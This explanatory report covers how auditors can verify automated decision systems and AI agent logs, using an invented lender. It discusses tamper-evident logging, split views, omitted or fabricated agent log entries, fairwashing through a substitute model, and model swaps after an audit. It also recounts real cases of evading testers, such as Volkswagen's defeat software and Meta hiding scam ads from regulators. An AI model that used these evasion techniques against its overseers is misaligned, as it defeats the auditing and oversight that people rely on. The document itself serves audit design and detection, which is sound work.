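The largest working example is Certificate Transparency. A website's certificate identifies the site's cryptographic key to browsers, so a rogue certificate lets an attacker impersonate the site. Browsers reject certificates that are not in a public log, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. This helps owners detect rogue certificates but cannot stop an issuer from making them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency, reports that by 2018 more than 60 percent of Chrome users' secure page loads and connections came with signed timestamps from at least two logs.

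Each log server signs and publishes its root, but it could publish different roots to different people. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) calls this a split view. The lender could show the applicant a log that includes the refusal of A-7731 and show the regulator a log that omits it. Both would receive valid proofs, and each log would stay consistent with its own past. The applicant and the regulator would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

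Getting people to compare roots is difficult. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) considers a government that attacks its own citizens, shows the rogue certificate only to its victims, and tries to block reports of the attack. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that direct communication between users is hard to build and does not scale, so someone other than the log's operator has to tell each user which roots others have seen.

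A witness is an outside organisation that signs a log's new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed. *Think Global, Act Local* shows that witnesses can prevent split views, not just discover them afterwards, even if the witnesses never communicate with each other. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) added a joint witness signature to Google's log server. A user can check this signature even if an attacker blocks contact with every honest server.

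Suppose there are five witnesses, and auditors accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. The lender would therefore need a dishonest witness, so it should not choose or pay the witnesses itself. Requiring signatures also makes the log less reliable, because the lender could not publish an accepted root while three witnesses were offline. *SoK* also warns that a log with too few witnesses may stall.

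Publishing a signed root protects only the entries made before it. In the logs that Shaw exported, up to several hundred of the newest events were not yet covered by a signed root. Shaw notes that a malicious operator could delete these events, but treats that threat as outside the study's scope.

### What Agent Flight Recorder detects and costs

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these techniques in a log for AI agents. It chains the entries and groups them into batches, each with a Merkle tree. It then hashes each batch's root together with the previous batch's value, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. It publishes the resulting hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, while the log entries themselves stay on the operator's machines.

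Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two, and recorded how often each set of protections revealed the change.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
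| Show a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90 percent means that the chain detected changes at nine positions out of ten. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry exists to expose them. Only published roots revealed the split view, shown in the last row. These results mostly confirm that the software does what the mathematics predicts. They come from one run of each test, and the tests assume that the verifier has the evidence it needs, such as an outside copy if someone has cut off the end of the log.

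The protections and the more detailed format together added about 27 microseconds per event to the 20 that plain logging took in the same test. The paper's summary gives the added delay as about 48 microseconds, but that is closer to the total. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and the software had to prepare and sign the publication.

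At the assumed prices, publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The invented lender would fill a batch of 100 only every day and a half, which is a long time to leave entries open to change. Publishing every hour instead would take 744 publications in March and cost about $1.70 on the cheaper network.

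Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. They recommend a blockchain when there is no neutral intermediary that both parties accept. *Mandato* (2026), another design for AI agents, has an outside service timestamp its Merkle roots. If that service qualifies under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and trust services, the timestamped roots would have a legal presumption of integrity.

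Agent Flight Recorder is designed to protect against an attacker who takes over the machine at some point. It protects entries made before the takeover but does not guarantee that later ones are true. A lender determined to deceive auditors controls its machine from the first day, so the system cannot guarantee that any of its entries are true. Published roots would still let an auditor detect changes made to the entries after publication. But the lender could delay publishing, which someone outside would have to watch for, or destroy the entries and leave the auditor with a root that proves only that a log once existed.

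### Chained logs under load

Each entry in a hash chain includes the hash of the previous entry, so software has to add entries one at a time. Otherwise, entries can be lost even when nobody tampers with the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that a plain append-only file silently lost 9.66 percent of records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32 percent when eight did.

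Shaw's system makes writers take turns, which avoids such collisions but limits speed. Sixteen writers sharing one chain added a median of 77 entries a second in total, compared with 215 when each had its own chain. Each entry kept the other writers waiting for 13 milliseconds, of which saving to disk took only about 2.5. A busy lender could give each branch its own chain, but the auditor would then need an independent list of branches, or a whole chain could go missing unnoticed.

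An honest operator can also have its software mark gaps in its own records. Shaw ran 17,810 tool calls by an AI agent, crashing the database, the decision service or a cache in most of the runs. Under the strict setting, no call ran without a recorded permission. Under the lenient setting, which is the product's default, calls went ahead during an outage, but each one left either a decision record or a marker showing that it had run without a decision. This default is reasonable for a careless operator, since an auditor can still see which calls ran without a decision.

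### An unaltered log can still be false or incomplete

If the lender's software records that an officer reviewed application A-7731 at 10:15 when nobody did, the hash, the signature and the published root will preserve that false entry just as they would a true one. But the lender can't change the entry later without detection, which helps if contrary evidence turns up.

An omitted entry leaves an auditor even less evidence. If the refusal of A-7731 never reaches the log, the software chains, signs and publishes the remaining entries, and every check succeeds. Zhao and colleagues extend their proof about omitted violations to this case, showing that even signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the operator's own entries cannot justify a verdict of "supported", because the omission changes none of them.

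A signed and chained log can pass its checks and still be incomplete. In one invented example, a firm's AI agent keeps such a log, which passes its checks and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues, a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications introduced into it, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

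*Mandato* therefore goes too far in stating that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". The auditor can verify that no entry has been removed since the system recorded and timestamped it, but that does not show that the system recorded everything.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for systems of several AI agents, makes missing log entries easier to detect by numbering events as they are captured. Separate recording components watch five kinds of event, such as calls to a model or a tool, and keep a running count for each channel. If event 1,204 is missing, the count jumps from 1,203 to 1,205. The timing matters because a lender that numbered its own entries after deciding which to leave out would produce a sequence with no gaps. The design keeps the recorders' signing keys inside protected hardware, but it does not cover channels that nobody watches.

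Certificate Transparency has an advantage that lending lacks. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so an attacker needs the log entry. A bank could perhaps apply a similar check to approvals by refusing to pay out a loan without proof that the approval was in the log. But a loan refusal takes effect whether or not anyone logs it, because the lender needs no one else's cooperation to refuse.

### Receipts let applicants check for omissions

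Signed receipts let applicants help check the log. In Certificate Transparency, as Shaw explains, a log's operator issues a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate within a set time, and auditors can later detect a failure to do so. The lender could likewise give each applicant a signed receipt on submission, promising to log the application and its outcome within, say, a day of the decision. The applicant can then ask for the 640-byte proof. If the lender cannot supply one that matches the published root, the receipt is evidence that the lender broke its promise.

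Few applicants would check the log, but a few may be enough to reveal omissions. Suppose the lender omits 300 applications and each of those applicants has a 1 percent chance of checking. The chance that nobody notices is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the lender omits only 20 applications, that chance rises to about 82 percent, so small numbers of omissions are much harder to detect.

The calculation assumes that applicants decide independently whether to check and that the lender cannot predict who will. Either assumption could be wrong. If all 300 relied on the same advice centre, and it had a 1 percent chance of checking them all and otherwise checked none, the omissions would go unnoticed 99 percent of the time. If the lender could limit the omissions to applicants who each had only a 0.1 percent chance of checking, the omissions would go unnoticed 74 percent of the time. People who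 have just been refused a loan may well differ from other applicants in how often they check. An auditor could do better by asking randomly chosen applicants for their receipts, provided that the list of applicants does not come from the lender.

If the lender issued receipts only after making its decisions, it could withhold them from the people it meant to omit from the log. A receipt for the application alone would not reveal a false outcome in the log, so the applicant would need to compare the logged outcome with the refusal letter. If a loan officer turned someone away before they submitted the form, that person would have no receipt.

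*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the party receiving an AI agent's action sign the receipt, so that the operator doesn't control the signature. For the lender, that party might be the outside firm that mails the refusal letters. Whoever stores the receipts can still withhold some of them. An auditor who asks for all of March's receipts may get ten when twenty exist, and each of the ten will pass every cryptographic check. *Notarized Agents* suggests sending receipts to several independent logs and querying all of them, so that hiding a receipt would require collusion among all the logs that had received it. It acknowledges that this still doesn't prove the set is complete.

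## What auditors can verify at each level of access

An applicant with a signed receipt may be able to prove that the lender left one application out of its log. An auditor needs an inspection point to find out how the model treats applicants in general, and the findings will depend on how much of the system that point exposes.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can test | What stays hidden |
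|---|---|---|---|
| Published data | Approval counts by group, or a file of past decisions | Whether the reported approval rates keep the lender's promise | Decisions missing from the data; how the model would treat other applicants |
| Black-box | Outcomes for applications that the auditor makes up | Whether changing one input changes the outcome | How the model reached each outcome; rare failures that no query triggered |
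| White-box | The model's weights and internal computations | Which inputs the model uses, and how | Why the lender wanted such a model; what happens to a decision after the model makes it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and answers from staff | How the lender built or chose the model, and which problems it knew about | Anything that nobody wrote down, or that the auditor did not know to request |

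The term "outside-the-box" comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. This access is separate from the other kinds because a regulator could read all of the lender's internal reports without querying the model.

### Published figures and released records

A count of approvals and refusals for each group is the least a lender can usefully publish. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only summary tables when it investigated a tax authority's algorithm for detecting childcare-benefit fraud. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the institute's analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

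Zaccour and colleagues tested how poor an auditor's data can get before the findings become unreliable. They trained one model to predict which people on parole in Georgia would reoffend and another to predict which New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then simulated audits for racial disparity, degrading the data in a different way each time.

Audits using summary counts still worked well when random noise was added to the counts to protect individuals. The noise changes a count by an average of 1/ε people, where ε is an adjustable setting. With 1,000 records, the audits were reliable if ε was at least about 0.5, or an average change of at most about two people. If the lender changed its count of 600 approvals by two, group A's approval rate would move by 0.2 percentage points. Privacy is therefore a weak reason for refusing to publish approval rates by group.

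Individual records let an auditor investigate more questions, but an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a sample of them. When the true disparity was 7 points, more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did 25 percent of samples of 500.

Missing inputs are harder to notice. When auditors ran the model on records that lacked an important input, a large disparity shrank towards zero. An auditor who doesn't have the full list of inputs cannot tell this has happened.

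Some organisations instead offer synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of the real ones. Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic data understated every disparity that appeared in the real data, and that one well-known generator made every model look fair. They conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness audits. A lender that offers synthetic data in good faith could still conceal a 20-point gap.

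### What a legally required interface returned

The best measurements of what operators release come from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to publicly accessible data, and most do so through research interfaces they run themselves. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, compared what two of these interfaces returned with what the platforms had shown users.

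Bekavac and Mayer set up controlled accounts that browsed Instagram before the 2024 US presidential election and TikTok before the 2025 German federal election. Over more than 200 hours, their software recorded over 4,000 recommended posts, along with all the data the platforms sent to the browser. They then looked for the same posts through the official interfaces and could get about 75 percent of the TikTok posts and 50 percent of the Instagram posts.

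The posts they did find came with much less information. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 parameters and the research interface returned 100. The missing ones seem to include fact-checking labels and signs that the platform had limited a post's reach, although Bekavac and Mayer had to infer this from the parameters' names. For TikTok, they cite a July 2023 comparison in which the interface offered 32 parameters and the website 186.

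The Instagram figure depends heavily on a follower cutoff. Meta, which owns Instagram, used to give full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49 percent of the recorded posts came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the cutoff to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. The latest cutoff would exclude only 2.5 percent of the same posts. Both platforms have changed their rules several times since the accounts collected their posts, so the reported losses don't describe the current interfaces.

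Other limits apply regardless of follower count. Meta allowed 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments a week, while the ten most discussed posts in the sample had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each. On TikTok, 54 percent of the political posts were still online by early March 2025, compared with 79 percent of the others, so researchers who collect data late will miss many of the posts that matter most to a study of elections.

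These gaps do not prove that either platform meant to hide anything. Users delete posts, TikTok leaves out creators under 18, and some losses look like software faults. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, started with about 260,000 videos from volunteers' viewing histories. When they requested 100 videos at once and some were no longer public, the interface could also omit videos that were still public. After repeated attempts, about one video in eight was public but unavailable through the interface. Some of these were advertisements or came from Canadian accounts, which TikTok excludes, but many were missing for no known reason. The interface returned no reason for missing videos, and the researchers could tell which ones were public only by collecting data directly from TikTok's website.

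Collecting data independently does not always show which source is right. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) sent the same queries to TikTok's official interface and two independent tools in August 2025. The tools agreed well on the videos of named accounts but returned very different results for keywords and hashtags. Nobody outside TikTok has the full set of videos to check the results against.

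### How researchers found an error in Facebook's data

From about 2019, researchers working with a consortium called Social Science One used a Facebook dataset on how people interacted with web links. In September 2021 they learned that it left out about half of Facebook's US users, because Facebook had accidentally excluded everyone whose political leaning it could not detect.

Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published on its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook apologised. Some researchers said they had lost months of work, and one reportedly feared the company was undermining them on purpose.

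*Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis with corrected data. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10 to 7 percent, so the faulty data had made Facebook look worse than it was.

Even 7 percent was too high, since the share was 2.5 percent in a representative sample from the research firm Nielsen. Facebook's dataset included only links with at least 100 public shares, and people share fake news publicly more often than other links. This cutoff, meant to protect privacy, distorted the result more than the missing users did. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* describes a related problem across 46 countries, where changes in how Facebook ranked posts altered which links reached 100 shares. This could swamp the social trends that researchers wanted to study.

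Giglietto found the error because Facebook had released two sets of figures that disagreed. A determined operator could have made them match, because it would control both.

### Black-box queries

Published data cover only decisions that the model has already made. With black-box access, the auditor can resubmit application A-7731 with one field changed, such as an income of 36,000 instead of 31,000, or a different postcode. If swapping postcodes reverses 80 of 1,000 decisions, the auditor has shown that postcode affects outcomes without seeing the model's weights.

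*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes this the minimum because other evidence doesn't determine how the model behaves. Two lenders could train models of the same design on the same past loans and still treat applicants differently. Queries test the finished model while revealing little about how it works, and the auditor can reuse them after the lender redesigns it.

The paper's guarantee that the answers match the system's behaviour in practice holds only if the lender connects the auditor to the model it uses for real applicants and does not tailor the answers to auditors. Even then, the auditor has not tested the loan officers who can overrule the model.

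Queries are also bad at finding rare failures. If the model mishandles one application in 10,000, an auditor who sends 1,000 random applications has a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* uses this as a central argument for deeper access. It adds that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and that an outsider cannot test the system's parts separately. If the lender's software applies a fixed rule after the model produces its score, the auditor sees only the combined result.

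### The audit as a hypothesis test

Whether an auditor has past decisions or fresh queries, there will usually be only a sample, and somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong. The lender keeps its promise of a gap of 10 points or less if

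g = |approval rate of A − approval rate of B| − 0.10 ≤ 0

An auditor who presumes compliance has to show that g is above zero. Presuming non-compliance shifts the burden of proof to the lender, who has to supply enough data to show that g is not above zero.

The auditor also has to choose how much risk of a false accusation to accept. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk, and the two groups' true approval rates are 60 and 40 percent. With 50 randomly chosen decisions from each group, the auditor would need to observe a gap of about 26 points to reject the presumption of compliance, which would happen only about 27 percent of the time. With 500 from each group, a gap of about 15 points would be enough, and the auditor would observe one that large about 94 percent of the time.

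A lender with something to hide would therefore rather hand over 50 records than 500 if the auditor presumes compliance. Fifty records would not help a lender that had to show it was compliant, because even equal approval rates in such a small sample could not rule out a true gap of more than 10 points.

New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify whether the test should presume that a tool complies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that a presumption of compliance gives employers a reason to release as little data as they can. Under that presumption, no amount of data can give a statistically significant finding that a tool complies, because the test can only reject its starting assumption.

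Testing many requirements at once also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor checks 20 independent requirements, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a lender that meets all of them still has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one check.

### White-box access

Some auditors have what researchers call grey-box access, which is slightly more than black-box access. The lender's auditor, for example, might see the score for each refusal, such as 0.41, and could then tell which applicants only just missed the cutoff.

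With white-box access, the auditor can compute how the score responds to a small change in each input and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. If the lender's model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the auditor can read off how much each one counts. Large neural networks are much harder to read, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* acknowledges that nobody has yet analysed them thoroughly at scale.

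One partial method is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict a fact about a person from the model's internal computations. The paper's example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. If a probe cannot predict from the chatbot's internals whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless replies. An auditor could also test whether a probe can predict applicants' groups from the internals of the lender's model. A failure might only mean that the probe was too weak, while a success would show that the information was there but not that the model had used it.

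How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that measuring differences in hiring rates does not clearly require more than black-box access, provided the auditor knows what the applicants are like. The same is true of measuring the lender's demographic parity gap. A claim that the model never uses postcode as a stand-in for group is harder to settle with queries alone, and white-box access would help.

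Since 2024, the argument over deeper access has mostly concerned frontier models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means in practice. They propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The deepest level would suit models whose abilities have jumped sharply, or evaluations where the decision to release a model depends on the results.

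Access also includes time, because evaluators need it to design tests and rerun them. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers had recently given other evaluators more time and let some of them read a model's written reasoning. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still wrote that access depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to black-box queries.

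### Training data, documents and staff

After establishing the 20-point gap, the auditor may want to know how it arose. The training data might contain few past borrowers from group B, or meeting minutes might show that managers knew about the gap in February and kept the model anyway. Neither fact is in the weights, and the second could matter a great deal in court because the law often takes intent into account.

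*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives an example from Facebook. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts in users' feeds gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked the company to justify it years earlier, although the formula alone would not have shown what people's feeds contained.

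Internal records are useful only if auditors know what to ask for. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request platforms' internal data. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers must name the data they want but cannot know everything a platform collects. A national regulator then decides what to request, and the platform may propose amendments. An auditor of the lender would have the same difficulty if the vendor had once tested the model for bias and nobody mentioned it. Interviews might reveal the test. The auditor could also ask for an index of all test reports, but the lender would compile it and could leave the test out.

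### Objections to deeper access

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets. A commercial model's most valuable secret may be its training procedure, and even grey-box access can reveal some secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a language model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. They add that an auditor who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another.

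Security is a stronger objection to giving access for the most capable models. Evaluators may receive a version without the usual refusals, which a malicious evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. A stolen loan-scoring model would do much less harm, but the lender's files contain the incomes and debts of thousands of people. The lender may also not be allowed to show anyone the weights, because they belong to its vendor.

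Some companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls the claim unsubstantiated and describes three ways to reduce the risk of leaks.

One option is an interface through which auditors submit white-box tests to run on the operator's servers, without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could first develop the tests on a mock model. Such interfaces are hard to design because some combinations of results would let someone reconstruct the weights. The operator also still runs the tests and returns the results, so this is a poor choice if the auditor suspects the operator of deception.

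Another way to protect trade secrets is to bring auditors to a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. A third is to use contracts and professional rules that punish disclosure, like those that already bind financial auditors who see confidential records. The paper argues that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

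These replies seem strong enough for a lender, because a scoring model is small and a supervised room with a few computers would cost little compared with the audit. For frontier developers, the safeguards take staff time that may be scarce, though Charnock and colleagues think common standards and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden. An auditor in the secure room could examine every weight of a model but would still need evidence that this model refused application A-7731.

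## When the operator shows auditors something different

Companies have shown testers something different from what their customers got, and one of the best records of this comes from the car industry.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. They couldn't meet the limits and still build a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software to cheat the official test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how it worked. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory using published driving patterns. When the software recognised one, it ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back sharply, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 590,000 cars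 sold in the US had such software.

The laboratory readings were accurate, but the cars met the standard only during testing, so repeating the test would have produced more passes.

Researchers found the difference by testing cars outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on Californian roads with portable equipment, according to the council's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Two of the cars also went through a laboratory test for comparison. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the US emissions standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20.

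The university published these results in March 2014. For more than 18 months afterwards, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. They could do this because the road tests had shown that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. The company eventually admitted the conspiracy in court and, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* reports, also pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents.

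The EPA, the US environment agency, formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, according to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A week later the agency announced that it would add screening for such software to its routine checks. A settlement later required Volkswagen to road-test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

### Scam ads in Meta's Ad Library

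Meta's Ad Library is a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were searching it for scam ads and, as Meta saw it, using the results as a simple test of how well the company dealt with fraud. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would cost it revenue. On 31 December 2025 Reuters used internal documents to describe Meta's response in a report that Carrier Management reprinted.

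Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from the ad library and the platforms. According to Reuters, they wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, their searches turned up fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days. Meta later built keyword lists for other countries to imitate regulators' likely searches there. It also made the library show only active ads by default, so ads it had already blocked no longer appeared in an ordinary search.

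Andy Stone, a spokesperson for Meta, replied that this was not misleading because the company removes the ads from its systems, not just from the library. Stone wrote that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform.

That is true, but it doesn't show how many scam ads are left. Imagine a platform with 10,000 scam ads, of which the regulators' usual keywords find 1,000. If staff delete those 1,000, the regulators' searches find none, but 9,000 remain on the platform. Stone also cited a 50 percent fall in users' reports of scams over the past year. That would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the regulators' keywords, although the figure is Meta's own.

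### Facebook's emergency changes during an election study

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook during the US presidential election. A random group of users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the normal feed, which is ranked by an algorithm. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed. The results, published in *Science* in 2023, seemed to suggest that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

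During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranking algorithm, many of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The article in *Science* did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used another Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the changes. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election, and concluded that the changes might explain a considerable part of the 40.9 percent.

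As a rough estimate, if the changes caused the whole 24 percent fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, because 0.591 ÷ 0.76 is about 0.78. This probably overstates the effect of the changes, since the fall began only on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their own estimate. Their data also include only links with at least 100 shares, the cutoff that distorted earlier research on fake news.

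Nobody outside Meta can do much better, because the company has not published the dates and effects of most of the changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One made posts that matched keywords for voter fraud claims less visible. Facebook ended it on 30 November, during the experiment, and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once.

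Guess and colleagues stand by their results, though they had warned in the article that a different ranking system might produce different results. The critics object that researchers have to register an experiment's design in advance, while a platform can change its algorithm halfway through without telling anyone. They don't accuse Meta of rigging the experiment, and in a statement from University College Dublin, their senior author applauded Facebook for the stricter feed.

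### Deception, clean-up and coincidence

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions the election study while discussing platforms that manipulate audits. The feed differed from normal during the study, but it differed for ordinary users too, and the election is enough to explain the change. Comparing what the tester saw with what other users saw at the time helps distinguish a change like this from a manipulated audit.

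| Case | Did testers see what others got at the time? | Why the result misled | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | No | Software recognised the test | Measurements outside the test |
| Ad Library | Yes, since Meta deleted the ads for everyone | Staff cleaned up where regulators looked | Searches that Meta could not predict |
| Election study | Yes, since the changes affected ordinary users | The algorithm was unusual in those months | A dated record of changes to the algorithm |

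Only Volkswagen ran two systems at once. The lender could do the same, clean up before an audit, or happen to change its cutoff score in the month the auditor sampled. An auditor who finds a discrepancy should rule out a coincidental change before alleging fraud. This is easier if the lender logs changes to its settings.

### Why one interface cannot reveal a consistent substitution

The lender's real model approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Suppose the lender builds a separate interface for auditors and connects it to another model that approves 60 and 50 percent. The auditor then measures a 10-point gap and reports that the lender has kept its promise to hold the gap to 10 points or less. Researchers call this fairwashing.

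Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since expanded) that the auditor cannot detect this from the interface alone. Their Lemma 1 covers any substitute that meets the fairness threshold. The argument, with the last two steps spelled out, is as follows.

1. The auditor sends a list of applications and receives an approval or refusal for each. The verdict can depend only on the list and the answers.
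2. If the lender's real model meets the threshold on this list, the lender has no reason to lie and returns the real answers.
3. If the real model fails, the lender looks for other answers to the same list that would pass. If there were none, every lender would fail on this list, and the audit could never clear anyone. In any audit that an honest lender can pass, such answers exist.
4. The lender returns those answers. Now imagine an honest competitor whose real model gives exactly the same ones. The auditor has the same list and the same answers from both companies.
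5. Any rule for reaching a verdict must therefore treat the two companies alike. If it clears the honest one, it clears the dishonest one, and if it accuses the dishonest one, it accuses the honest one too.

More queries and better statistics don't help the auditor, because both companies would give the same answers to every query. An auditor might still detect a careless substitution, for instance if the interface approved an application on Monday and refused the same one on Tuesday. The lemma concerns an operator that avoids such inconsistencies, which a determined one can do by running a complete second model.

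White-box access has the same weakness if the lender chooses which weights the auditor sees.

When the auditor has no other evidence, a clean result is evidence only about the interface, and the auditor has to trust the lender that customers get the same model. The lemma doesn't show how often operators cheat. Most lenders may well connect auditors to the real model, if only because several employees would have to know about a second one and any of them could report it.

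### Changing the model after the audit

The lender could also show the auditor its real model and replace it after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness the replacement can introduce.

In their setup, the auditor picks up to B applicants from a fixed list and sees the model's decision on each. The lender may then install any model it likes, as long as it gives the same answers for those B people. Otherwise the auditor could send the same applications again and notice the change. The lender wants to make the gap between the two groups as wide as possible. Whichever applicants the auditor picked, the gap can grow by at least

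max{(N − B) / s_max, 0}

Here s_max is the number of people in the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the lender could reverse to widen the gap, namely the refused members of the group it favours and the approved members of the other group.

If a lender approves 500 people in each of two groups of 1,000, the gap is zero. To favour group A, the lender can approve the 500 people in A it had refused and refuse the 500 in B it had approved, so N is 1,000. If the auditor has checked 400 decisions, the bound is (1,000 − 400) / 1,000 = 0.6.

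The 0.6 assumes that the auditor uses the checks as well as possible, on 200 of the refused people in A and 200 of the approved people in B. The lender can't change those decisions, but it can still approve the other 300 refused people in A and refuse the other 300 approved people in B. Group A's approval rate then rises to 80 percent and group B's falls to 20, so a model that passed the audit with no gap now has a gap of 60 points. To bring the bound down to 10 points, the auditor would need to check 900 of the 2,000 decisions.

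An auditor also wants the sample to reflect the model's true gap, which makes the problem worse. If the auditor samples equal numbers from each group and the sample must show the gap to within 5 points, the bound in this example rises to 0.79, because some of the checks now go to people whose decisions the lender did not want to change.

The 0.6 also depends on the auditor knowing which group the lender will favour. If all 400 checks go to refused people in A and approved people in B, the lender can favour B instead, by up to 100 points. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing applicants protects the auditor better than random sampling, because the auditor can't infer one applicant's answer from another's. In the example, any 400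 checks leave 160 points between the lender's most extreme options. The auditor can target the checks as above, which leaves 60 points in favour of A and 100 in favour of B, or sample at random, which leaves about 80 each way.

These worst cases assume that the lender can install a model that makes any set of decisions, and that it wants the largest possible gap. A real lender also wants its loans repaid, so it is unlikely to approve nearly everyone in one group and refuse nearly everyone in the other.

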